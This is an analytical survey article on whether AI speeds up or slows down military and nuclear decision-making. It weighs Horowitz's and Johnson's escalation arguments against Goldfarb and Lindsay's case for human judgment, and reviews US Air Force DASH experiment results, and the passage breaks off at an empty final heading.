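# Does AI Speed Up Military Decisions? The Dispute in Security Studies

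## The argument that AI speeds up decisions and makes escalation likelier

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, spot targets, draft plans and guide weapons. Security scholars disagree about how this affects the pace of military decisions. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, and James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, have warned that faster machines could leave leaders with less time to think. They worry about inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe through steps that nobody meant to have that effect. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reply that AI makes human judgment more important, so wars may slow down. The warnings focus mainly on nuclear weapons because no government can take back a nuclear strike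 ordered in haste.

### What "speed" means

Military writers commonly describe decision-making as a loop. A commander observes the situation, orients himself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. The US Air Force officer John Boyd gave the loop its usual name, the "OODA loop", from the initials of the four steps. It appeals to soldiers because the side that completes the loop faster acts on current information while its opponent is still responding to an earlier situation.

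Much of the dispute depends on whether "faster" refers to cycle time or throughput. Cycle time is how long one decision takes, from first information to action. Throughput is how many decisions an organisation completes in a given period. In a hypothetical targeting cell, ten analysts each need five hours to check one target, so the cycle time is five hours and the throughput is two targets an hour. Adding ten more analysts would double the throughput to four targets an hour but leave the cycle time at five hours.

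Throughput can rise while individual decisions get slower. The average number of open cases equals throughput multiplied by average cycle time, a relation operations researchers call Little's law. Suppose new software helps the original ten analysts finish two and a half targets an hour, but also sends them so many proposals that forty cases are open at any moment. Throughput has gone up by a quarter, but the average target now takes sixteen hours.

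Escalation depends on how much time events leave for a decision. During the Cold War, a government that detected a missile launch had ten to thirty minutes before the warheads arrived. A president in that position has one decision to make, so making it in time matters far more than how many decisions the government can make in an hour. The enemy's speed helps determine how much time there is.

The effect on speed also depends on the type of system. An autonomous weapon, in the words of a 2012 Pentagon directive, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" once someone has activated it. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or plans for people to approve. People need time to review these proposals, a delay that autonomous weapons eliminate.

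In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), an interview in Texas National Security Review, Horowitz says that autonomous aircraft carrying out a mission set by humans may fight at machine speed and still be under human supervision. He says people worry more about a regional commander who lets an algorithm match targets, sensors and shooters across a whole war.

### Weapons that outrun their commanders

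The speed argument began with weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) noted that a remotely piloted aircraft has to send pictures to its operator and wait for a command. An aircraft that decides for itself avoids this delay, which gives it an edge over a remotely controlled opponent and puts pressure on rivals to match it. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, acknowledged this pressure in 2016. He said the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines except when events moved too fast for humans to react, but that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

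Altmann and Sauer feared that this race would produce crisis instability, where each side in a tense moment has reasons to attack before it has had time to collect reliable information. But they also noted that autonomous weapons could destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene, which gives militaries a selfish reason to keep a human in the decision chain.

Horowitz developed the case in "When Speed Kills", an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the summary of a talk with the same title, names the two properties of autonomous weapons on which he built it: they may operate faster, and they may reduce human control over choices on the battlefield. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, later restated the part of the argument that leads to nuclear war. Put together,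 the steps run roughly like this:

1. Militaries adopt AI partly in order to fight at "machine speed" and get inside the opponent's decision cycle.
2. The people who might notice a mistake and stop it then have less time to do so, or have no role at that point at all.
3. Each government sees that the other side's forces are getting faster. It begins to fear that it could lose a conventional war, or lose its own leadership, before it could make a reasoned choice about nuclear weapons.
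4. A frightened government protects itself in advance. It may plan to launch on warning, which means firing before enemy warheads land and on the strength of sensor data alone. It may pre-delegate, which means giving local commanders authority to fire beforehand. Or it may strike first.
5. With any of these policies in place, a false alarm or an accident is more likely to end in a real attack.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Faster weapons don't necessarily favour their owner, because the enemy may have them too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, reported Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker defeat as well as quicker victory.

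Horowitz's conclusions in 2019 were more guarded than his title. According to Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, a review of the journal issue that carried the article, Horowitz argued that speed could tempt states to strike first but that doubt could hold them back. Commanders may not trust their own autonomous weapons to work, and they can't know how the enemy's weapons are programmed to respond. Horowitz thought the technology was unlikely to upset peacetime stability in the short term but was less sure about the long term. The article doesn't show whether the temptation to strike first is stronger than the doubt.

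In the same issue, Caitlin Talmadge studied nuclear, precision-targeting and command technologies from the Cold War. According to Grauer, she found that these technologies rarely created a reason to escalate by themselves and more often accelerated pressures that had political and military origins. Her finding supports the modest claim that AI makes an already dangerous crisis move faster, but counts against the claim that AI turns a calm situation into a war.

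"When Speed Kills" is about weapons. It doesn't claim that a headquarters staff with an AI planning tool will produce orders sooner, so evidence that such a staff had become slower would not refute it. People on both sides of the wider debate tend to conflate claims about weapons with claims about staff work.

### Johnson's routes to nuclear war

Johnson, whose book *AI and the Bomb* appeared in 2023, extended the argument from weapons to the systems around a nuclear decision: early warning, intelligence, command networks and the public information that leaders absorb along with everyone else. Johnson (2022) wrote in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that AI in isolation was "unlikely to be a strategic game changer". He expected it to reinforce the effects of other advanced weapons, which already speed up war and shorten the time for decisions.

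Johnson sets out the mechanisms most clearly in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. He adapts the work of the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to the fog of war, military doctrines that favour attack, and the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to defend itself look threatening to its neighbour. Johnson argues that AI aggravates all three.

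The escalation argument most directly tied to speed is that AI leaves less time between moves. In a conventional war, each side responds to the other's last move. If both respond faster, the fighting reaches a dangerous level sooner, and diplomats have fewer pauses in which to stop it.

False information also makes the pauses less useful. Johnson gives two examples. In 2018, a mobile phone alert wrongly told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way. In 2019, disinformation spread through social media after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, and he says it inflamed Indian politics before India retaliated against Pakistan. Neither case depended on AI, but they show that false messages can spread in a crisis between nuclear powers, and Johnson infers that cheaper and more convincing fakes would make matters worse. The inference is plausible, though he concedes that the effect of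 such techniques in a nuclear crisis remains untested.

His third mechanism is entanglement. Some states run their nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems. An attacker might disable those systems, for instance by cyberattack, just to win a conventional battle. If the defender sees its nuclear communications failing and can't tell whether a disarming strike is coming, it has a reason to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Speed matters because the defender needs time to find out what the attack was for.

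The resulting war could be accidental, if a malfunction or false alarm sets it off, or inadvertent, if deliberate but limited moves escalate further than intended. Johnson adds "catalytic" war, which a third party triggers. At a seminar reported in NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, he described non-state groups using AI-assisted cyberattacks to manipulate information or damage early-warning satellites and radars. They would aim to convince one nuclear power that another was about to attack.

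### The "flash war" over Taiwan

The book opens with a fictional nuclear war between the United States and China, a version of which Johnson published in 2022. In the story, both governments have rushed decision-support systems into use before they finished testing them. At 06:30 one day in June 2025, a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. Bots and deepfakes worsen the dispute. By 07:15, there are cyber intrusions into American and Taiwanese military systems, and Chinese mobile missile launchers are on the move.

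At 07:20 the American system classifies all this as a major threat and recommends a show of force. Five minutes later the White House authorises an autonomous bomber to fly over the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese system raises its estimate of the danger and, at 07:45, recommends a limited conventional strike on American forces, including the base on Guam. China's military leaders approve it at 07:50. At 07:55 the American system warns of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear strike. The exchange that follows kills millions of people, and afterwards the designers of the two systems can't explain what their software did.

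In the 2022 version of this account, leaders approve the strikes, and neither side has fully autonomous weapons. The catastrophe results from AI decision support and requires leaders to accept, within about five minutes, a recommendation to attack another nuclear power. Stratheia's *AI and the Bomb*, a summary of the book, instead describes a blind trust in AI to make "fully autonomous decisions".

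A story like this can show that a sequence of events is coherent and reveal conditions that a planner might otherwise miss, such as two untested systems each treating the other side's precautions as preparations for attack. It can't show how probable the sequence is. Johnson chose every step, including the one that most needs evidence, that leaders under pressure would defer to the software rather than pick up a telephone. Some of the background was implausible even in 2022, since the story gives President Tsai Ing-wen a third consecutive term, which Taiwan's constitution forbids.

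Johnson (2022) defends the use of imagined futures in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, arguing that defence planners mostly extend present trends into the future and are too confident that they can control a crisis. Imagined futures can expose those assumptions if the scenarios are falsifiable, realistic and plausible. That is a good reason to write them, but they are not evidence that AI has shortened anyone's decisions.

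Reviewers disagree about the book. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) called it the most important recent book on preventing nuclear war and praised its account of how errors could combine faster than people can follow. Modern Diplomacy's *AI and the Bomb* (2024), a review by Abbas Hadir, a student of strategic studies in Islamabad, admired its clarity but said that some readers may find it too bleak and that it sometimes lacks precise empirical evidence for its conclusions. The complaint about evidence is hard to answer because much of the case rests on scenarios and analogies. The charge of bleakness is only partly fair to Johnson's wider work, since he wrote in the 2022 article that AI could improve commanders' awareness of a situation and allow "more time to make informed decisions".

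### Horowitz's revision of 2026

That possibility, which Johnson mentions in passing, is central to Horowitz's 2026 article. Horowitz still thinks that fear of fast conventional war could push states towards launch on warning. But he now also describes an opposing effect, in which faster detection gives leaders more time to decide. The time a leader has to decide is roughly the time until impact minus the time staff spend detecting and confirming the launch. If a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive and the staff need ten, the leader has twenty. An algorithm that detects the launch sooner and cuts the ten minutes to five gives the leader twenty-five.

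Speeding up one part of the system can therefore allow longer deliberation in another. Horowitz connects this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and suggests that earlier detection could leave time for more of the slow kind. Whether it does depends on how people use the extra minutes, for example to check the warning or to prepare a strike.

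In a footnote, he argues that perceived speed influences a state's behaviour more than actual speed does. A government that believes its rival can destroy its leadership at machine speed may pre-delegate launch authority even if the rival's AI is slow and unreliable. The escalation argument can therefore hold even if AI does not speed up military decisions. This also makes the argument harder to test, because timing decisions in a command post doesn't measure what the other side fears.

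Horowitz proposes that perceptions of a new technology change in three stages. In the early stage, people expect more from the technology than it can deliver. Users are then prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over their own better evidence. In the interview, he gives the example of an algorithm that is right 80 per cent of the time but that people treat as if it were right 90 or 95 per cent of the time. The article cites the Patriot air-defence system, whose operators in 2003 trusted its identification of friend and foe too much and fired on friendly aircraft.

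Disappointment leads to what Horowitz calls the trust gap, in which the technology has improved but people trust it less than they should. He compares this with Union generals in the American Civil War who kept using muzzle-loading guns when better rifles were available. In early warning, a trust gap could mean that officers ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. With experience, users reach calibration, where their expectations match what the system can do. An experiment by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn partly supports this sequence, finding that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias. The sequence is a sketch, and Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies never go through a cycle of hype and disappointment.

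The Soviet false alarm of 1983 illustrates the risk in the first stage. An early-warning system called Oko reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Oko did not use machine learning, so the case is not evidence about modern AI. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might have learned to trust a system that is almost always correct, or that the armed forces might have abolished the post. War might not have followed if Petrov had passed the warning on, since his superiors could still have doubted it.

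Horowitz gives most weight to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate can wait, however fast the enemy's forces move, but one that has doubts has a motive to automate or delegate. Horowitz expects the risk to be higher in North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, than in the United States. He thinks Russia's interest in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, fits this pattern because Russia regards its conventional forces as inferior.

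AI may weaken states' confidence in their second-strike forces, which is supposed to keep them cautious, by helping rivals track mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that it will do so soon, because a launcher can move before a strike reaches it and watching the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors. But in the Texas National Security Review interview he allows that one could argue that only the United States has a reliable second strike, since Russia and China have worried for decades about an American attack on their leadership. If Russia and China doubt that they could retaliate, the condition behind his reassurance holds for very few countries.

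He is more reassured by the interests of leaders, who like to keep the final say and a way out of a crisis and would lose both by delegating a launch to a machine. He adds that autocrats may still be tempted to delegate, because automation lets them depend on fewer officers who might be disloyal.

The available evidence cannot settle any of this. Horowitz thinks that states are at too early a stage in adding AI to their nuclear forces for anyone to measure its effects, and that even a weak empirical claim about how algorithms will affect nuclear stability is hard to make. Britain, China, France and the United States have said that they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to check, because hardly any government would let a rival inspect the software in its nuclear command system.

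## The argument that AI makes human judgment more important

Horowitz and Johnson ask what happens when machines take over military tasks and do them faster. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, think this question leaves out most of what commanders do. In "Prediction and Judgment" (2022), an article in *International Security*, they argue that AI makes prediction easier and so makes the other parts of a decision, including human judgment, more valuable. They expect conflicts that involve AI to bring "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy".

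The article is partly a reply to the escalation argument. In a footnote that the strategy website OODA Loop reprinted, Goldfarb and Lindsay list "When Speed Kills" and an article by Johnson among works that imagine wars of "AI substitutes", in which machines replace people. They want to study AI's complements instead, which become more useful when people have more AI.

### The four parts of a decision

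Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which correspond roughly to observing, orienting, deciding and acting in Boyd's loop. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from available data, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, and so which prediction should lead to which action.

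A bank can use software to estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but it also has to decide how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief.

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical military case in which software puts the chance that a van is carrying rockets at 80 per cent. One commander thinks the harm of hitting the wrong van would be three times the benefit of hitting the right one, so she should strike only if the chance is above 75 per cent. Another thinks the harm would be nine times the benefit, so he should strike only if it is above 90 per cent. She therefore strikes and he does not, although both have the same prediction.

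In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier paper for the Brookings Institution, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue that making prediction easier should increase the demand for judgment, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. An organisation that can predict more easily will make more predictions, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one. Goldfarb and Lindsay see a precedent in guided weapons, which let armies use smaller forces but required more elaborate command to choose precise targets.

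An important exception is when people can specify in advance exactly what to do in each situation. A machine can then apply one human judgment to thousands of cases, which tends to concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation. If the right response depends on local details, people have to make a new judgment each time, which spreads decisions downwards.

The 2020 paper sorts military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is:

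| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Logistics suits machines because peacetime bureaucracies have already set clear goals and kept good records. An autonomous weapon with a clear goal but poor data might fire on civilians or friendly troops. Intelligence work has plenty of data, but the data can stop being relevant when the mission changes, and people have to notice when that happens.

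The table also shows how claims about fast weapons and slow staff work can both be right. For example, missile defence could speed up while campaign planning slows down. A weapon can act quickly because someone has defined its task beforehand. Goldfarb and Lindsay, however, are mostly interested in the table's bottom row.

### Why they expect slower wars

In their 2020 paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay question the claim that AI will speed up combat and make inadvertent escalation more likely. They accept that war could become faster and more volatile, and that AI may speed up particular operations. They also expect many tasks in logistics and administration to be fully automated. But they doubt that these gains will make a whole war faster or more decisive.

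One reason is that faster and more precise operations require coordination among more units, government agencies and allies, each with its own priorities. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces to need better-educated staff and more continuous collaboration. Junior soldiers would have to assess the data behind a prediction, understand the local politics and sometimes repair the software. As more people share in a judgment, more of them can block it, which could lead to second-guessing and paralysis.

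The other reason human judgment becomes more important is that an opponent who can't beat an AI system at one problem has an incentive to change the problem. It might corrupt the data, spread disinformation, or present targets that are morally harder to attack. The abstract of the 2022 article, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022), likewise predicts that military organisations will grow more complex and that data and judgment will become attractive targets.

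Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, added that commercial AI depends on conditions that war tends to destroy. Companies have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems, and courts to enforce their contracts, whereas wars are rare and unpredictable, and both sides try to mislead each other. He wrote that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away, and compared current hopes with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. Its supporters argued that interception required the speed of automation, but the organisation and software around it proved frustrating.

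In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) pointed out that advanced American forces failed to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will deliver quick victories, but it is weak evidence about how long a targeting decision takes. He also noted that both sides in Ukraine use drones in a war of attrition. But people can make many of their decisions in seconds during a war that lasts years, so a long war doesn't refute the argument that faster weapons cause escalation.

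Lindsay's scepticism about speed does not make him optimistic about peace. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two states try to divide something they both want and can fight if they fail to agree. Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 100 and the stronger state would win a war 60 per cent of the time. If fighting costs each side 10, the stronger state expects to gain 50 from war and the weaker one 30. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. If AI halves the cost of fighting for each side, that range shrinks to between 55 and 65.

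AI could also leave the two states less certain where the range lies. A weapon that depends on surprise is hard to show to a rival without making it less useful, so the rival may underestimate it. Lindsay concludes that AI's overall effect on war is indeterminate, because AI can change military power, costs, demands and uncertainty in different ways, and governments may differ on how and why to use it. In his account, secrecy and misjudgment could lead to war even if no one decides in a hurry.

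### How decisions can get slower while output rises

AI could affect cycle time and throughput differently. In an invented example, a targeting team spends ten minutes collecting data, twenty on prediction, twenty on judgment and ten on action. The AI cuts prediction to one minute, but it may also produce three candidate targets instead of one. A single officer reviews them in turn, and the team then acts on all three at once.

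| Case | Collection | Prediction | Judgment | Action | Total minutes | Minutes per candidate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI, one candidate | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| AI, one candidate | 10 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 41 | 41 |
| AI, three candidates, full review | 10 | 1 | 60 | 10 | 81 | 27 |
| AI, three candidates, short review | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 9 |

With three candidates and a full review, the cycle time rises from 60 minutes to 81, and throughput rises from one candidate an hour to about 2.2. Two officers could therefore disagree about whether AI had sped the team up, if one measured the wait for a decision and the other counted targets.

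The commander could get the cycle time back to 41 minutes by having three officers review the candidates at the same time. That requires more staff, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would predict, and coordinating the officers would probably take some extra time.

Or the officer could spend two minutes on each candidate instead of twenty, which saves 54 minutes, while the AI saves only 19 on prediction. The team could have got most of the original speed-up without AI. The old twenty-minute prediction with a two-minute review of one candidate takes 42 minutes, only a minute longer than using AI with a twenty-minute review. A shorter cycle time is therefore weak evidence that AI has improved a decision, unless we also know whether the review changed.

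A two-minute review of a target can be careful if commanders and lawyers have already spent weeks deciding which targets are acceptable. The officer may only need to check that the target fits the rules they set. Timing only the review leaves out those weeks of judgment.

### What the economic model supports

The argument draws partly on economic work by Goldfarb, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans. Their paper *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018) models a person choosing between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky action that might turn out better or worse. The person could be in either of two situations and uses prediction to find out which. Working out whether the risky action would be better than the safe one in that situation requires judgment, which takes time.

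The model measures how efficient judgment is with a number between 0 and 1:

efficiency = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

Here λ is the chance of working out the payoff in one period of thought, and δ is the fraction of its value a payoff keeps if it arrives one period later. Efficiency is high when people can work out the payoff quickly or lose little by waiting.

In an invented example, the safe action yields 10 and the risky action yields either 18 or 0, with even odds throughout. At an efficiency of 0.7, judgment takes too long to be worthwhile, so the person chooses the safe action whatever the prediction is, and even a perfect prediction is worth nothing. A perfect prediction is worth 1.2 at an efficiency of 0.8 and about 2.2 at 0.96. Its value then falls to 2.0 at an efficiency of 1, because someone who can judge that quickly can consider both situations without waiting to learn which one is real.

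Prediction and judgment are complements only over a certain range of difficulty. Agrawal and colleagues summarise the condition as judgment being "not too difficult", and they prove that the two become substitutes when judgment is very easy. This is awkward for the military argument because Goldfarb and Lindsay stress how difficult judgment is in war. The model implies that in the hardest cases, a leader with a better prediction may still fall back on a default.

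Judgment can become more valuable without taking more time. A person who knows which situation has arisen needs to think only about that one, which is one of the main benefits of prediction in the model.

Agrawal and colleagues also consider a version with many possible situations. People can program machines to handle the common ones, because someone has already worked out the best response. In situations that nobody can predict, machines can follow a default. Human judgment matters most in between, where AI can identify the situation but nobody has decided in advance what to do. The effect of better AI on the need for people depends on whether it adds cases to this middle group or lets machines take them over.

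This seems to contradict the table in the 2020 paper, which leaves tasks with sparse data and difficult judgment to people. The best reply is that the model has a safe default and no enemy. In war, holding fire may be disastrous, and an enemy who learns the default can exploit it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a single agent and suggest extending it to several decision-makers. I think the reply defends human judgment successfully, but it means the prediction of slower wars depends on the informal argument about organisations and enemies, with little support from the mathematics.

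### Whether language models only predict

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote when AI was best known for tasks such as recognising images, translating text and winning board games. Language models now draft plans and compare courses of action, which looks more like judgment.

Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner, used AI models in live planning at the headquarters of US Forces Japan. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) reported that the models quickly produced coherent accounts of what the headquarters was for. Each account organised the work neatly but distorted part of it, usually by putting one of the command's roles below another. Because drafts took little time to produce, the planners could compare several and see where each failed. They eventually advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one hierarchy.

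Denzel concludes that the models made drafting faster but couldn't determine which objective mattered most. He thinks staffs should use the time saved to slow down and examine the hard choices, though he has seen staffs treat a coherent draft as if it were a decision. His account fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory well, but it is one planner's experience and includes no timings.

In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard defend the distinction on technical grounds, arguing that language models produce text by statistical inference and only appear to deliberate. This doesn't settle how useful the models' advice is. A system might predict an experienced commander's choices well enough for a staff to use its predictions in place of the commander's judgment. Agrawal and colleagues themselves suggest that people might study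 human judgments and program some of them into machines.

A better defence is that judgment involves authority as well as skill. Software that perfectly forecasts a commander's choice still isn't responsible for it, and Denzel argues that someone with authority has to set priorities because the data doesn't contain them. Hill and Gerras (2026), writing for the US Army War College, question even this, asking whether an AI programmed to minimise human risk might make more compassionate nuclear decisions than a leader assisted by AI. And even if authority is a good reason for humans to decide, we can't infer from it how long they will take.

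### Options that never reach the commander

In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that AI can remove options before a commander sees them, which could make judgment both more necessary and less common. A commander with automation bias can at least see the alternatives. In the case Talbert describes, the screen shows one target and the commander can only approve or reject it.

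He gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring hotel cameras when a man left by a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head lowered. The software gave that camera a low priority and promoted more confident matches from elsewhere. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that the man had left, and then recognised him by his uneven walk. The anecdote illustrates how the problem can arise but is not evidence of how common it is.

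Talbert wants military doctrine to require systems to show alternative targets and competing explanations. He also suggests having one person find a target and another authorise the attack, and hiding the AI's confidence score until an analyst has made an initial assessment. He accepts that some of these checks would be impractical in missile defence, where seconds matter.

His objection shows a weakness in the comparison with bread and butter. Shops stock more butter when customers will pay for it, but no rising price prompts an army to supply more judgment when it runs short. If superiors reward officers for the number of targets they process, the officers have a reason to spend less time on each.

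Goldfarb and Lindsay can reply that they are describing what armed forces need to use AI well. They expect leadership, training and doctrine to separate winners from losers, so forces that neglect judgment should do worse and have a reason to change. This pressure to change works best when mistakes are visible. An army may never learn about a better option that its software filtered out, and a government may not get a second chance after a nuclear mistake.

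Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory gives people the clearest advantage over AI in the decision to go to war. Lindsay says AI cannot judge what is worth killing and dying for. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will defer to AI on this decision anyway, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. Promises to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons only partly address the problem, because a president could keep the final say while software determines which warnings and options the president sees.

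## What timed exercises, surveys and war games show

The most detailed public figures on how fast AI works beside a military staff come from the US Air Force. In 2025 it began a series of two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers from private companies and the Air Force write software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons during a fight. The battle managers test it in simulated combat. The Air Force divides command into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each 2025 experiment covered a small part of that process.

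### Seconds against minutes

The first DASH, in April 2025, came closest to timing a whole staff. American and Canadian personnel fought one simulated battle with their usual tools and then another with the new software. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that, according to official results, the staff made decisions seven times faster with the software, dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions.

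The staff worked seven times faster but dealt with only twice as many problems, possibly because the software sped up only part of the work. If that part had taken a little under 60 per cent of the staff's time, making it seven times faster would double the output. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because the staff used the software in the second battle, which the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* calls "similar but not identical" to the first.

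The DASH 2 experiment, in July 2025, tested choosing a weapon for a target that staff had already identified. Officials said in the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The software was about as accurate as the people.

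Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs DASH, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about sixteen minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's options would not have worked. He gave the example of software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He expected a person would have to check the options "for the foreseeable future".

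By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times as fast as the people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that it was sixteen times as fast. Claude's count of ten options against three is also far short of a thirtyfold increase. An airman who took part put the unaided time at about ten minutes. They may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task. The software was clearly faster at this step, but it's hard to say by how much.

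In September 2025, DASH 3 moved from single weapons to courses of action, the plans a commander can choose from. Six companies and an Air Force team built the tools, and American, British and Canadian personnel took part. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took around nineteen minutes. The evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best system's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the people's.

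The Air Force compared the best of several systems with typical human performance, on problems deliberately chosen to be unfamiliar to the human participants. Ohlund explained the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The participants mostly knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant had only two years' training. They had about twenty pages of documents to read beforehand, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. These conditions make 48 per cent a poor estimate of what an experienced staff would achieve on its usual work, though they may resemble a real war, in which staffs face unfamiliar problems.

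The winning company had also put the spreadsheets into a consistent format and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. The one-minute figure doesn't include the time this took. Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect such work, and in a war someone would have to keep doing it as the information changed.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organisers added airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of mistake Claude described. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

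### Timing options and timing decisions

The headline figures from DASH 2 and DASH 3 measure how long it takes to draft options, but not how long a commander needs to compare them, ask questions and choose one. Henley quotes a participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Someone still had to finish those plans, and the one-minute figure doesn't include that work.

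The extra options also take time to read. At ten seconds each, an officer would need fifty minutes to look through 300 solutions to one problem, about three times as long as Claude says the unaided teams took to draft theirs. The DASH 2 software ranked its recommendations so that the officer could look at only the first few. That saves time, but the software then removes most of the options before anyone sees them, which was Talbert's worry.

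Drafting is also a small part of planning. Ohlund's team counts thirteen steps in developing a plan that forces can carry out, and DASH 3 tested one of them. If each step took nineteen minutes and they ran in sequence, the whole process would last just over four hours. Cutting one step to a minute would save eighteen minutes, or about 7 per cent. The real steps surely differ in length, and software may speed up others, but drafting nineteen times faster could still leave the commander waiting almost as long for a finished plan.

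In May 2026 the Air Force tried linking several planning steps in an experiment called MASH. One tool suggested possible actions against a target, another matched weapons to those actions, and a third added supporting forces to make a full plan. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the software.

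Sochia's figure is more useful than the drafting times because it describes finished work by a human team. If it's right, checking the software's output did not use up all the time the software saved, which counts against a strong version of the argument that AI slows staffs down. But it is one participant's estimate, after a week of practice, and it measures how many taskings the team finished in a given time rather than how long each one took. Each tasking took roughly ten minutes if the team did them one after another, and longer if it worked on several at once.

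The team also did not make the final decision in every case. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and instead prepares options for a general. The exercise could therefore show that the general receives options faster without showing that the general decides faster. Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect the delays to come while the general decides.

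The Air Force has not published full results for 2026. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that analysis of the MASH data was continuing and that early trends showed a significant acceleration. Another DASH followed in July, with software that recorded how each trial went. Henley reports faster work in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* but gives no times. In the same article, Ohlund said that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time" and that coming experiments would make people weigh trade-offs with no perfect answer. Those experiments would be better tests of Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory, provided that the Air Force measures how long people take to weigh the trade-offs.

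The service developing the software supplied all these figures, and it has an interest in good results. To check them, outsiders would need to know how long each human decision took, with and without AI, and how every system scored.

### How people respond to advice from AI

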